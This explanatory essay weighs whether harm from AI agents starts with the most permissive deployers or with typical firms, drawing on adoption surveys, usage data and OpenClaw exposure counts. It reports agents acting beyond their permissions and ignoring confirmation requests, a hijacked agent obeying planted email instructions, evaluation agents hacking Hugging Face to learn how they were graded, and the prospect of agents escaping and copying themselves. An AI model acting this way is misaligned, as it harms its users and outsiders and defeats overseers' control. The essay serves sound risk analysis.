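# Do AI agent risks begin with the most permissive deployers or with typical firms?

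## The question: whose use of agents sets the date of harm

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or changing files. Organisations use agents in different ways. At one firm, an agent drafts replies to customers, and an employee reads each draft before sending it. At a two-person startup, an agent has the password to the production database, the live store of every customer's records, and runs overnight while both founders sleep. Both agents may well use the same underlying model. The employee can delete a bad draft before it reaches a customer, but a mistake by the startup's agent may destroy the records before the founders wake up.

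Most firms that use agents are closer to the first arrangement than to the second, and people draw opposite conclusions from this about when agents will start to do serious damage. One view is that the danger grows as typical firms adopt agents, which would leave years to prepare. The other is that typical firms have little effect on the date, because a few founders like those two are enough for serious damage to start.

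### What the deployer decides

There is no settled definition of an agent. The one above follows Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), whose researchers wanted something they could count in usage data. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) defines an agent more narrowly, as a system that pursues complex goals with only limited human oversight. The reply-drafting system hardly qualifies under that definition, since a person checks everything it writes. The broader definition is better for comparing careful and careless users, because the narrower one excludes many of the careful users.

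The deployer is the person or organisation that puts an agent to work and decides what it may do. Gardhouse and colleagues, who study how the European Union's AI Act applies to agents, distinguish the deployer from the company that trains the model and the company that builds a product on it. They argue that the model's developer cannot fully foresee risks that appear only once somebody has combined the model with particular tools in a particular setting. The startup's founders, for example, chose to hand over the database password, and the model's developer had no part in that choice.

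European law defines "deployer" more narrowly. The European Commission's *Article 3* page on the AI Act defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in the course of a personal, non-professional activity. This excludes a hobbyist who runs an agent on a home computer. But a hobbyist's agent can email strangers as easily as a company's can, so any account of when harm begins has to include hobbyists.

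The two deployer decisions that matter most are permissiveness, which is how much an agent may do without a human approving it, and access, which is the set of systems, data, money and credentials it can reach. They vary separately. An agent that runs unattended for hours on an empty test machine has a very permissive deployer and almost no access. A hospital agent that can open any patient's file, but must ask a nurse to confirm each lookup, has wide access and a strict deployer. The startup's founders have been permissive and have also granted wide access.

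An agent's approval settings do not reliably show how permissive its user is. In early 2026 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for approval of each action by default, and users had to switch on auto-approve to let it act without confirmation. But users who are asked for approval may give it without much thought. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the prompts they see, and the company thinks approving can become a habit. Users who have switched the prompts off may still be watching the agent work. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users auto-approve more often than beginners and also interrupt the agent more often.

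Diffusion is the process by which use of a technology spreads through a society. Rank all firms by how far they have adopted agents, and the one in the middle is the median adopter; early in diffusion, that firm may have no agent at all. A tail deployer belongs to the small minority who give agents the most access and the least supervision, without intending harm. ("Tail" is the statistician's word for the thin end of a distribution.)

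"Most permissive" and "typical" are relative terms, so a deployer who looks reckless one year may look ordinary two years later without having changed anything. Later in 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode", which replaces most approval prompts with automated checks, the default on several of its subscription plans. Only a minority of users had worked without step-by-step approval in February, but by the autumn many new users started that way.

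### The two positions

The best-known case for the first position is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that the benefits and risks of AI arise mainly when people deploy it, and much less when laboratories develop it. They distinguish adoption, the decision of one person, team or firm to use a technology, from diffusion, the wider process by which adoption rises. They say diffusion is only as fast as organisations can change their habits, which has taken decades for general-purpose technologies such as electricity. They also argue that a system has to prove itself in less critical work before anyone trusts it with consequential decisions, and that a system that takes its instructions too literally will fail those earlier trials.

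Together, these points seem to imply that the risk from agents begins with typical firms, though the reader has to supply part of that conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor say in a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the core of their thesis is a causal account of how AI and society affect each other, and that no specific forecast of impacts is essential to it. Someone could accept the whole account and still expect an early disaster at a careless startup.

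*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is the obvious text for the second position. It is a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The group accuses them of looking only at the most conservative actors, when the most aggressive ones will determine how fast adoption goes. In its medical example, a hospital that wants software to predict sepsis goes through meetings, a contract, technical integration and staff training. Meanwhile, its doctors have started asking a chatbot whether their treatment plans miss anything, without needing a medical director's approval.

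This argument needs adjusting before it applies to the date of harm, because the reply's claim is about the speed of adoption, and a chatbot that comments on a treatment plan is not an agent. The aggressive adopters who matter most to the AI Futures Project are the AI laboratories themselves, the government and the military, not hobbyists or small startups. Early adopters are also not necessarily careless. A laboratory may adopt agents first and supervise them closely, while a small firm may adopt them late and give them all its passwords. Where it concerns tail deployers, the second position takes the idea that extremes can matter more than averages and applies it to supervision.

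The two camps agree more about the average case than their titles suggest. In November 2025, members of both published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk. They agreed that AI would spread through the economy fairly gradually until the arrival of "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can do. They also agreed that a good average record can hide rare failures more extreme than any a person would commit, and that nobody should give present AI systems autonomous control over critical systems. The two positions on timing differ on whether every deployer will follow that last recommendation.

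### Three dates that "arrive" can mean

Someone who says that agent risk has arrived, or is a decade away, could be referring to at least three different events.

The earliest possible start date for agent risk is that of the first recorded incident. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The paper classes near misses as hazards instead. The definition is still broad, because financial loss to an organisation counts as harm to property. In an experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues describe, an Anthropic agent ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, lost over $1,000 and gave away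 a games console. Read literally, the definition covers that loss, so by this first measure agent risk has already begun.

A stricter meaning is the first serious harm to outsiders. Perset and Aranda reserve the term "serious incident" for events such as a death, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to property or communities, and they leave it to each jurisdiction to decide what is serious. Their definition does not depend on who suffers, but for the question of timing it helps to count only harm to outsiders, because harm to the deployer and harm to other people (spillover harm) raise different problems. A founder who loses the company's own files suffers from a risk the founder chose to take, whereas if the founder's agent publishes the medical records of ten thousand strangers, those strangers suffer from a risk they did not choose.

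The software developer Willison (2025) seems to have had something like this second date in mind when he worried about prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that an agent will read. He asked whether anyone would care about it without a headline-grabbing case of real economic harm. He wrote this in December 2025, the same month the *Journal* reported its vending-machine losses. Small incidents were already on record, but he was waiting for a different kind of event.

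The third date is when expected yearly harm becomes large. Expected harm is the chance of each kind of damage over a year multiplied by the size of that damage, added up across all deployments. This is close to the European Commission's legal definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. What counts as "large" is a matter of choice. An insurer might choose the year in which agent errors become one of its main sources of claims.

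The first date cannot fall after the second, since every serious incident is also an incident. The third can fall almost anywhere, because expected harm from agents could be large in a year when little happens, just as a town below a cracked dam has a large expected yearly loss even in years when the dam holds. The second and third dates can also be hard to tell apart. Perset and Aranda allow smaller incidents to add up to a serious one, so many minor errors at ordinary firms could together qualify without a single dramatic failure.

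Much of the apparent disagreement about when agent risk begins comes from dating different harms. Suppose that a hobbyist's agent wipes his own photographs in year one, a startup's agent leaks the ten thousand medical records in year three, and agent claims start to affect insurers in year twelve. Three sensible people could date the arrival of the risk to year one, year three and year twelve. Someone who reasons from slow average adoption may have excellent grounds for year twelve, but that reasoning doesn't rule out the startup's leak in year three. Nor does the leak show when insurers will be affected.

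The remaining disagreement is about the size of the harm. If a single small deployer could cause a harm that outweighed all other harm that year, the expected total could be large while the median adopter was still reading drafts. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a control failure by a "relatively inconspicuous deployer" might lead to catastrophe, for example if an agent escapes and copies itself. They classify this as misalignment, in which a system acts against the intent of its developer or user, and they call catastrophic misalignment speculative because it is uncertain whether the true risk is above zero. The AI Futures Project rejects treating speculative risks as a separate class and giving them low priority. Readers who agree with Narayanan and Kapoor on this point can keep the three dates well apart, but those who agree with the AI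 Futures Project can't be sure that the dates are far apart.

### Who the tail deployers are

Reckless startups are the permissive deployers that come to mind first. They are short of staff and time, and an agent that waits for approval takes up both. They also hold other people's data almost from the day they open, so their mistakes can quickly harm people outside the company.

Hobbyists usually have less supervision. Some run agents on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run independently, so no supplier can see what the agent is doing or cut it off. But hobbyists' agents usually have access to less, mostly the hobbyists' own files and accounts. One specialist IBM interviewed about OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers, thought personal use was probably less risky, especially on a separate device.

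Early adopters who grant full access overlap with the hobbyists, but many of them know what they are doing, or should. *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026) reported security experts' warnings about the software. Expertise did not protect the director of AI safety at Meta. According to Krebs on Security (2026), she had told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, but it began rapidly deleting her email inbox. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. The loss was hers alone, so the episode belongs to the first of the three dates. It also shows that permissiveness is not always deliberate, since the agent acted without the confirmation she had asked for.

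Permissive employees inside cautious firms are the hardest deployers to detect. The AI Futures Project notes that people often use AI at work against company policy. Another of IBM's interviewees doubted that workplaces would deploy OpenClaw soon, but said it still exposes employers if staff use it on work devices. The deployer, meaning whoever decides what the agent may do, is then the employee. A firm may truthfully report in a survey that it has barely adopted agents while someone in its accounts department has connected one to the payment system. This complicates the choice between typical firms and the careless minority, because some of that minority work at typical firms.

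Tail deployers do damage by accident and would usually pay to avoid it, whereas attackers such as thieves, spies and saboteurs look for the most damaging use of an agent and work to make it succeed. Incident counts do not always separate accidents from attacks. Perset and Aranda include intentional misuse under the "use" of an AI system, so a rising total may reflect more crime, more carelessness or both.

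Hijacked agents are hard to classify. A stranger plants instructions in an email, and a careless deployer's agent carries them out. The stranger is malicious, but could do little if the deployer had given the agent no access to anything valuable or had required it to ask before sending money. Such a case therefore belongs with the tail deployers as well as the criminals in deciding whose use of agents brings harm forward.

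## How far the most permissive users are from typical firms

Nobody has ranked deployers by how much they let their agents do, so no single figure measures the gap between typical firms and the most permissive users. The available figures measure different things. The US Census Bureau counts firms that use AI, Anthropic counts stretches of work and single actions by agents that run on its models, and security companies count copies of OpenClaw that owners have left open to the internet.

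### The typical firm

In its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the Census Bureau asks American businesses whether they have used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms had done so between November 2025 and January 2026. By early May 2026 the share was 19.8%, and the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* gives 37% for firms with 250 or more employees. Later figures are similar. TechInformed, describing a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, reports just over 21% for the second quarter of 2026. Dror Poleg's chart of the survey data, which runs to 9 August, shows use rising with firm size, from about one-fifth of the smallest firms to more than one-third of the largest.

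All of these shares are below half, so the median American firm reports no AI use, as does the median firm with 250 or more employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* shows that rates reach 50% to 60% among very large firms in information, professional services and finance. But 57% of firms that use AI use it in no more than three business functions.

Other surveys give much higher numbers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), written for the Federal Reserve, compares the Census figure with two of them from November 2025. In a survey of workers, about 41% used generative AI in their jobs. In a survey of executives, firms that had adopted AI employed about 78% of the labour force. Allen thinks the biggest reason for the gap is who gets counted. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, and the Census survey gives each of them the same weight as a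 large firm. The executives' survey weights firms by number of employees.

Weighting can explain only part of the gap. When the Census researchers weighted their own results by employment, the share rose from 18% to 32%, still far below 78%. The wording of the survey questions probably explains some of the rest. The Census Bureau used to ask about AI "in producing goods or services", and when it switched to "any business function" in November 2025, reported use in manufacturing more than doubled. Allen adds that senior leaders may feel pressure to say their firms use AI. So the typical firm does not use AI, but the typical worker may well have an employer that does, depending on which survey is more accurate.

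None of these surveys counts agents separately. A bakery that used a chatbot to write its newsletter answers yes to the Census question, and so does a bank whose agent moves money between accounts. The share of firms with agents should therefore be lower than the share that report using AI, provided that respondents know what their staff are doing. But about one respondent in ten answers "do not know", according to Allen. The Census paper also found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms reported using it in a business function. It notes that staff sometimes use AI where the firm has not formally adopted it.

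### How long users let an agent work

For the other end of the range, the most detailed data come from Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, which measures how long turns last in Claude Code. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. The 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes about three months later, in early January 2026. By then it was about sixty times the median.

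The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that the mix of users changed as their number doubled between January and mid-February, and that people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. If new users explain the drop, the percentile used to measure the longest turns could have fallen without any change in how the most permissive users behaved.

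Even a typical Claude Code user differs greatly from the Census Bureau's median firm. A later Anthropic study reports that the tool's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

The percentile also describes turns, so it does not show which users were behind them. The long turns could come from a small group who leave the agent alone for an hour every day, or from many ordinary users who do so once a month for a big job. The figures on auto-approve come closer to describing users. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran on full auto-approve, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. If working without step-by-step approval were enough to make someone a tail deployer, a large share of Claude Code's experienced users would qualify.

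It probably isn't enough, because experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching for trouble. It also mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input whether or not anyone is watching carefully. The approval figures predate the change that made auto mode the default on several plans, so they are a poor guide to how many people now work without approval prompts.

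A more recent dataset shows longer turns, but their length may mean little. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* used records of Claude Code sessions at companies in the spring of 2026 and found a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes, roughly double Anthropic's. The median was one minute, the shortest length its method can record. In a small sample of the longest runs, one agent spent over three hours waiting for an automated build-and-test process to finish, and another checked on something every ten minutes and produced nothing. Jellyfish Research classed 83% of the longest turns as having low supervision, meaning that a human was active for at most 30% of the time. Long turns contain little human activity partly by definition, because a turn ends as soon as a human steps in.

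Turn length is an imperfect sign of recklessness for other reasons too. A faster model finishes the same job sooner, and a user who splits a job among several agents gets shorter turns without watching any of them more closely. Most importantly, turn length doesn't measure how much access an agent has, and an agent with enough access can delete a customer database in about a second.

The turn lengths suggest that the most permissive users could have given agents more freedom. Anthropic compared them with an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic notes that the two numbers are not directly comparable, since METR's refers to human working time and comes from tests with no real consequences. Still, it concluded that users were giving agents less freedom than the models could handle.

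### What the agents could do

Almost everyone who uses Claude Code is writing software. To see a wider range of uses, Anthropic also sampled 998,481 tool calls from customers who build their own agents on its models. A tool call is a single action, such as reading a file or sending an email. Anthropic had Claude assess each call in context. By its assessment, 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, 73% had a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% looked irreversible.

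These averages are probably a little too reassuring. Anthropic's staff checked Claude's work by hand and found that it sometimes identified a human where there was none, so the true level of human involvement is likely lower. Involvement also fell as tasks got harder, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. But the sample also makes some agents look more alarming than they are. Several of the riskiest groups of actions seem to have been security tests, and Anthropic could not tell whether an agent's cryptocurrency trades were real.

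The most useful number for comparing the careless minority with everyone else would be the share of irreversible actions that had neither a safeguard nor a human involved. It can't be calculated from the three percentages. The 0.8% amounts to about 8,000 calls in the sample, and a human might have checked all of them or none. The sampling also favours agents that make many small calls, such as coding agents, over agents that make one important call a day. And when Anthropic grouped similar actions, it left out groups with too few customers to protect their privacy. This excludes the rarest uses, which may include those of the most reckless deployers.

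Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, examined 177,436 published tools built on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. Some only let an agent read or analyse information. Others, which Stein calls action tools, let it change something, for example by editing a file or sending money. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of total use. Most of that growth came from general-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer.

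Stein's figures are about access, which Anthropic's turn lengths don't measure, and they suggest that users were giving agents much more of it. But "use" here means downloads, which Stein could track for only about a quarter of the tools, and a download doesn't show whether an agent ever called the tool. An agent may also need a person's approval before using an action tool. The users are again mostly programmers, since tools for software work made up 90% of downloads. That fits Anthropic's finding that software engineering accounted for nearly half of all tool calls, with no other field above a few per cent. A shift this large among programmers could happen with almost no change at the median firm.

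### Personal agents left open to the internet

OpenClaw gives the clearest view of permissive users outside professional software work. Its owner controls it through a web page that, by default, opens only on the computer running the agent. Many owners want to reach their agent from anywhere. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, describes how they rent a cheap cloud server, get an error because the software blocks insecure remote connections, and then disable or bypass the check. An exposed control page is therefore better evidence of carelessness than a long turn, because the owner had to override a protection to expose it.

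Published counts of exposed copies of OpenClaw range from about 900 to about 500,000, all from a period of about two months. The lowest comes from the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly. According to Xcitium's *ClawdBot Security Flaw Exposes 900+ AI Gateways Worldwide*, he used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to look for pages titled "Clawdbot Control", after the software's original name. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* used a similar title search about a week later.

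Cruz, of the security company Bitsight, instead tested the agent's usual port (the numbered channel where it listens for connections) across the whole internet once a day for 13 days and counted every distinct copy he saw, including any that had since gone offline. A third company, SecurityScorecard, keeps a running total that updates every 15 minutes, according to its *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*. The total started at just over 40,000 copies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* notes that these shared 28,663 internet addresses, so the total can't be read as the number of owners. Penligent, a security vendor, traces the press figures of 135,000 and 220,000 to later readings of the same total.

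The highest count is the least documented. Etay Maor, an executive at the security company Cato Networks, looked the number up on Censys during an interview with VentureBeat and read out "almost half a million". The article does not include his search terms. A week later, CyberDesserts searched the same service, published the exact query and found about an eighth as many (*What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*, 2026).

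| Date in 2026 | Exposed copies | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January | over 900 | O'Reilly, reported by Xcitium |
| 31 January | 21,639 | Censys |
| 27 January to 8 February | over 30,000 | Cruz |
| Early February | 40,214 | SecurityScorecard, reported by Infosecurity Magazine |
| Later in February | over 135,000 | SecurityScorecard, reported by Penligent |
| 24 March | about 500,000 | Maor, reported by VentureBeat |
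| 31 March | 63,070 | CyberDesserts, using Censys |

It is unclear from these counts whether exposure was rising or falling. CyberDesserts compares its own count with the 135,000 and concludes that exposure fell by about 53% in six weeks as owners responded to warnings. But exposure nearly tripled between the two documented Censys counts, from 31 January and 31 March. The search terms changed each time, so neither comparison is like for like. The counts with a published method mostly suggest that tens of thousands of copies were exposed at any one time in February and March. The half-million figure has nevertheless reached academic work. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTELD*, repeat it from press coverage without adding new evidence.

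Some exposed copies of the agent still restrict access. The University of Hong Kong's alert *Hundreds of Exposed Clawdbot Gateways Leave API Keys and Private Chats Vulnerable* described the first 900 as unauthenticated, meaning that anyone could use them without a password, but Censys found that most of the copies it saw required an access token. Modat's *Moltbot Unmasked* (2026) located 1,487 machines that were announcing the agent's presence and could open the control page on only 88 of them, although a separate search found 635 accessible pages. A password may not help much, since Cruz found that the software accepted a single letter as one. MITRE (2026), a non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, records that a researcher found hundreds of exposed control pages in January and could take over agents through them.

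The scans do not show what fraction of OpenClaw's users were careless, because nobody knows how many people were running it. They also miss every agent on a home computer that does not accept outside connections, however broad the agent's permissions. CyberDesserts points out that closing the port removes a copy from the count but does not change the agent's permissions. Cruz matched addresses to organisations and found most copies at technology companies, a category that includes cloud providers that rent servers to individuals. He also found some in healthcare, finance and government, so the owners are not all hobbyists.

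Users' own accounts give some idea of what goes wrong. Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,*, collected more than 25,000 Reddit posts about OpenClaw from January to July 2026. They used two language models to filter the posts, then read the remaining candidates themselves and found 162 that described a concrete security concern. They added 180 security reports from the software's official repository and identified 521 weaknesses across both sets. Of these, 35.3% were failures of access control, such as agents acting beyond the permissions their owners thought they had given. One user complained that an agent had started sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. Another woke to find that an agent had spent the night retrying a failed task and running up charges.

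The study's percentages describe complaints. People who post about security are not a representative sample of OpenClaw's users, and the researchers did not check whether each weakness was real. Some posts are also second-hand. One of the 162 warns of "900+ exposed Clawdbot gateways", which appears to repeat O'Reilly's count. The study does support the claim that the problems users report are mostly about who and what can reach the agent. A lack of logs or alerts made up only 3.5% of the weaknesses.

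### What model providers cannot see

Anthropic and OpenAI can't settle the matter from their own records, because they see only part of what happens when someone uses an agent like OpenClaw. The agent program runs on the owner's machine and sends the model a request each time it needs to decide what to do next. Anthropic says it has no reliable way to join separate requests from a customer's agent into a single session. It also can't see what happens to the model's answer afterwards, and a request can look the same whether a person reviews every action before it takes effect or the program carries it out at once.

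OpenClaw also works with models from several companies, as Li and colleagues note, so when an owner switches between them, each provider sees only part of the agent's activity. An owner who runs an open-weight model at home sends no requests to any provider. If that owner also keeps the control page closed to the internet, the agent appears in neither Anthropic's data nor a security scan. A hobbyist with no business won't receive the Census Bureau's survey either.

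## What slow adoption implies about risk, and what it does not

Narayanan and Kapoor have the best-developed explanation of why firms are slow to adopt AI. That explanation is an argument about the economy, and it does not by itself show that serious harm will also come slowly. They make several other arguments about safety, which depend much less on slow adoption by firms.

### Four stages between an invention and its effects

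In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from the laboratory to society into four stages: invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. They use "innovation" to mean building products with those methods, such as a code editor with AI built in. Narayanan's slides on the essay list what slows each stage.

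Invention slows when researchers crowd around popular ideas, as they did during the decades when the field neglected neural networks. The "capability-reliability gap" holds back products, because a system can often do a task long before it can do it dependably. Narayanan and Kapoor call this gap a major barrier to useful agents. An agent that books the right flight nineteen times out of twenty works well in a demonstration, but a traveller stranded on the twentieth trip will go back to booking by hand.

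People can adopt a technology only as fast as they learn to use it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so seldom that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Diffusion is even slower because organisations have to restructure. Electric power did little for factory productivity until owners redesigned whole buildings around the production line, and the gains came nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station.

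The later stages also slow the earlier ones, since developers need to see a product in real use to improve it. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not safely let them learn at that pace on public roads.

An invention has to pass through all four stages to change the economy, but an accident can happen after only some of them. Somebody has to invent the model, somebody has to build the agent, and one deployer has to switch it on, even if nobody else ever does. By Narayanan and Kapoor's definitions, that last step is adoption, and one person can decide on it in an afternoon. The reliability gap may even make accidents more likely at this point, because careful buyers will avoid an undependable agent, leaving a dangerous tool to careless ones.

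Their September 2025 guide, on the AI as Normal Technology newsletter, describes a change that makes that step easier. In the 1990s, computers were expensive, connections were slow and there were few websites, so most people had some practice with the internet before they used it heavily. New AI capabilities now reach everyone at once. Narayanan and Kapoor bring this up to explain why adoption feels faster than it is, and they still expect habits to change slowly. But a careless founder who wants the newest agent can have it the day it comes out, without any practice.

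### Caution in consequential work

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence that safety slows adoption comes from software that makes predictions about individuals, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. They compiled about 50 uses of such software, most of which had important consequences for the people concerned. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques, and none used the kind of model behind today's chatbots.

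They think a major reason is that nobody can foresee all the ways a complex model might fail. A sepsis prediction tool from the software company Epic seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing the tool was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Regulators enforce some of this caution, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medical devices.

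The AI Futures Project considers this evidence outdated because it reflects the 2010s, when only institutions could put such software to use. Its reply, by Scott Alexander, cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which adoption among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in one year. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their AI as Normal Technology guide that "deployment is not diffusion". They say the important measures are how many people use a capability, for how long and for what. They point to an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

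This is a good answer for the typical doctor, though the figures are now old. It is less convincing for the unusual doctor. Narayanan and Kapoor say that malpractice liability, professional codes and device regulation prevent "widespread irresponsible use" in medicine, but a few doctors could still be irresponsible without such use being widespread. Most tail deployers are not doctors, and a hobbyist has no licence or professional body to worry about.

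A rule about consequential tasks is also hard to apply to agents, because the task can be a poor guide to the stakes. Clearing out an inbox is a minor task, but an agent with enough access to do it may also be able to delete years of correspondence or write to everyone in the address book. Regulators who examine software for detecting sepsis have little reason to examine software for tidying email. So a deployer can give an agent a great deal of power without facing the safety limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

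*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 blog post, argues more broadly that slow institutional adoption tells us about institutions, not about the technology they are adopting. That goes a little too far, since Epic's tool was unreliable and hospitals had good reason to be wary of it. But the argument is fair when applied to timing, because data on cautious institutions can show when those institutions will adopt agents, and a careless founder will adopt them without waiting for those institutions.

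### How a system earns trust

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay bears most directly on careless deployers in its reply to a thought experiment in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a robot that is asked to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible and takes the request so literally that it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal. They argue that people would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with anything important. They call this staged approach "a fundamental feature of how organizations adopt technology".

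The staged approach prevents harm only if the deployer starts with work in which failure does little damage, the fault appears during that work, somebody notices it, and the deployer withholds wider access until it is fixed. A large firm with a security team and a legal department routinely does much of this. A founder who gives an agent the production password on its first day skips the trial and loses the chance to notice faults before granting wider access.

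Narayanan and Kapoor are describing how organisations normally behave, and they say elsewhere in the essay that they aim to describe the median outcome, so the founder is not strictly a counterexample. But their description can't be used to predict when the first serious harm will happen, because it would have to hold for nearly every deployer with access to something valuable, and it clearly doesn't.

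*Open season* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the analyst firm Gartner called OpenClaw an "unacceptable cybersecurity risk", which is the institutional caution Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. Yet about three months after its release, the project had 196,000 stars (a kind of public bookmark) on the code-sharing site GitHub. Buntz also reports 2 million weekly users, but that number is hard to check because people run the software on their own machines.

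Large companies also skip the trial stage. The AI Futures Project cites Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. In 2025 its owners released an update that the group describes as untested, and Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The group attributes this to Grok taking instructions to avoid political correctness too literally, a fault that earlier trials are supposed to catch.

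X put Grok back after a short break when it had posted abuse, and according to the AI Futures Project, millions of people kept asking it factual questions. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this was a failure in a less critical setting, and so part of how a system loses trust. But if users keep relying on a system after a public failure, the last step in the staged approach is less dependable than it sounds.

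The original essay contains similar cases. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a New York City chatbot, evidently released without adequate testing, that told businesses to break the law. They also say that the developers of an early Bing chatbot did not anticipate the long conversations in which it behaved erratically, and that Google seemingly never tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures. They add that the Bing and Gemini failures were fortunately not in highly consequential applications. That is true, but it means the harm was limited by luck rather than by a process in which trust has to be earned.

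*AI is Not Normal Technology* goes further and says that AI already has access to consequential decisions. One of its examples is the Pentagon's request to use Anthropic's best model for "all lawful purposes". The request shows that the Pentagon wants wide access, but not that anyone granted it without testing, and Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis. The post gives a more useful example when it says that many people let AI answer their emails and text messages without checking the replies. They have given AI the power to make promises in their name, probably without any trial period.

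Even a deployer who runs a trial can draw the wrong conclusion from it. Epic's sepsis tool did well in the company's internal tests. In a paper described by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and their coauthors propose that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. A founder who watches an agent complete fifty tasks correctly learns something about its accuracy, but may still not know what it will do when a file is missing or a website changes.

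### When the test itself does the damage

In September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan revised their position in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They admit that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies are developing and evaluating models, and that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions to control their agents.

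The events that changed their minds took place at AI laboratories. In the most prominent one, hundreds of OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation got access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. This trial harmed an outside company, whereas the staged approach assumes that an untrustworthy system will fail in trials, where it can't hurt anyone.

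Kapoor and Narayanan say that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, similarly blames the recent testing failures at leading laboratories on faulty test environments and says that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented them. If so, these failures resulted from a lack of care. OpenAI has money and specialist staff, which a two-person startup usually lacks.

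The comparison is imperfect because laboratories deliberately test agents on hacking, while a startup that wants help with its accounts does not. Still, the incident shows that a company can have the resources to test safely and not do so. It also weakens the claim that risk comes from deployment rather than development, because an agent that can reach the internet during an evaluation can affect outsiders even if no one would call it deployed.

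### Who has to keep agents under control

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor give developers and deployers the main responsibility for preventing accidents, rather than relying on slow adoption alone. They expect market forces to motivate both groups in many cases, with safety regulation filling the gaps. They predict that poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense".

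They are sceptical of having a person approve every action, because they expect that the person would end up rubber-stamping requests or that a less safe competitor would win. They prefer monitoring that calls in a human when something looks wrong, automatic cut-offs, reversible actions, and "least privilege", the security principle of giving each user or program only the access it needs. Claude Code users approve the great majority of the prompts they see, which suggests that the worry about rubber-stamping was right.

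These are sensible methods, and a careful startup could use most of them, but in most of these cases the deployer has to set them up. An agent's developer can offer a restricted mode, but a hobbyist who finds it annoying can turn it off. So human control, as Narayanan and Kapoor describe it, depends on the same deployers whose carelessness creates the risk.

*Lab vs. Life*, an essay on their work that both men reviewed in draft, identifies this dependence. According to the essay, the normal-technology view rests mostly on one prediction and one choice. The prediction is that there is no fast path to AI general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of past technologies. The choice is to resist the temptation to take humans out of the loop and neglect other safety measures. One of the two men responded that companies have good commercial reasons to avoid AI they can't control, and that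 he expected competition to produce many new control methods.

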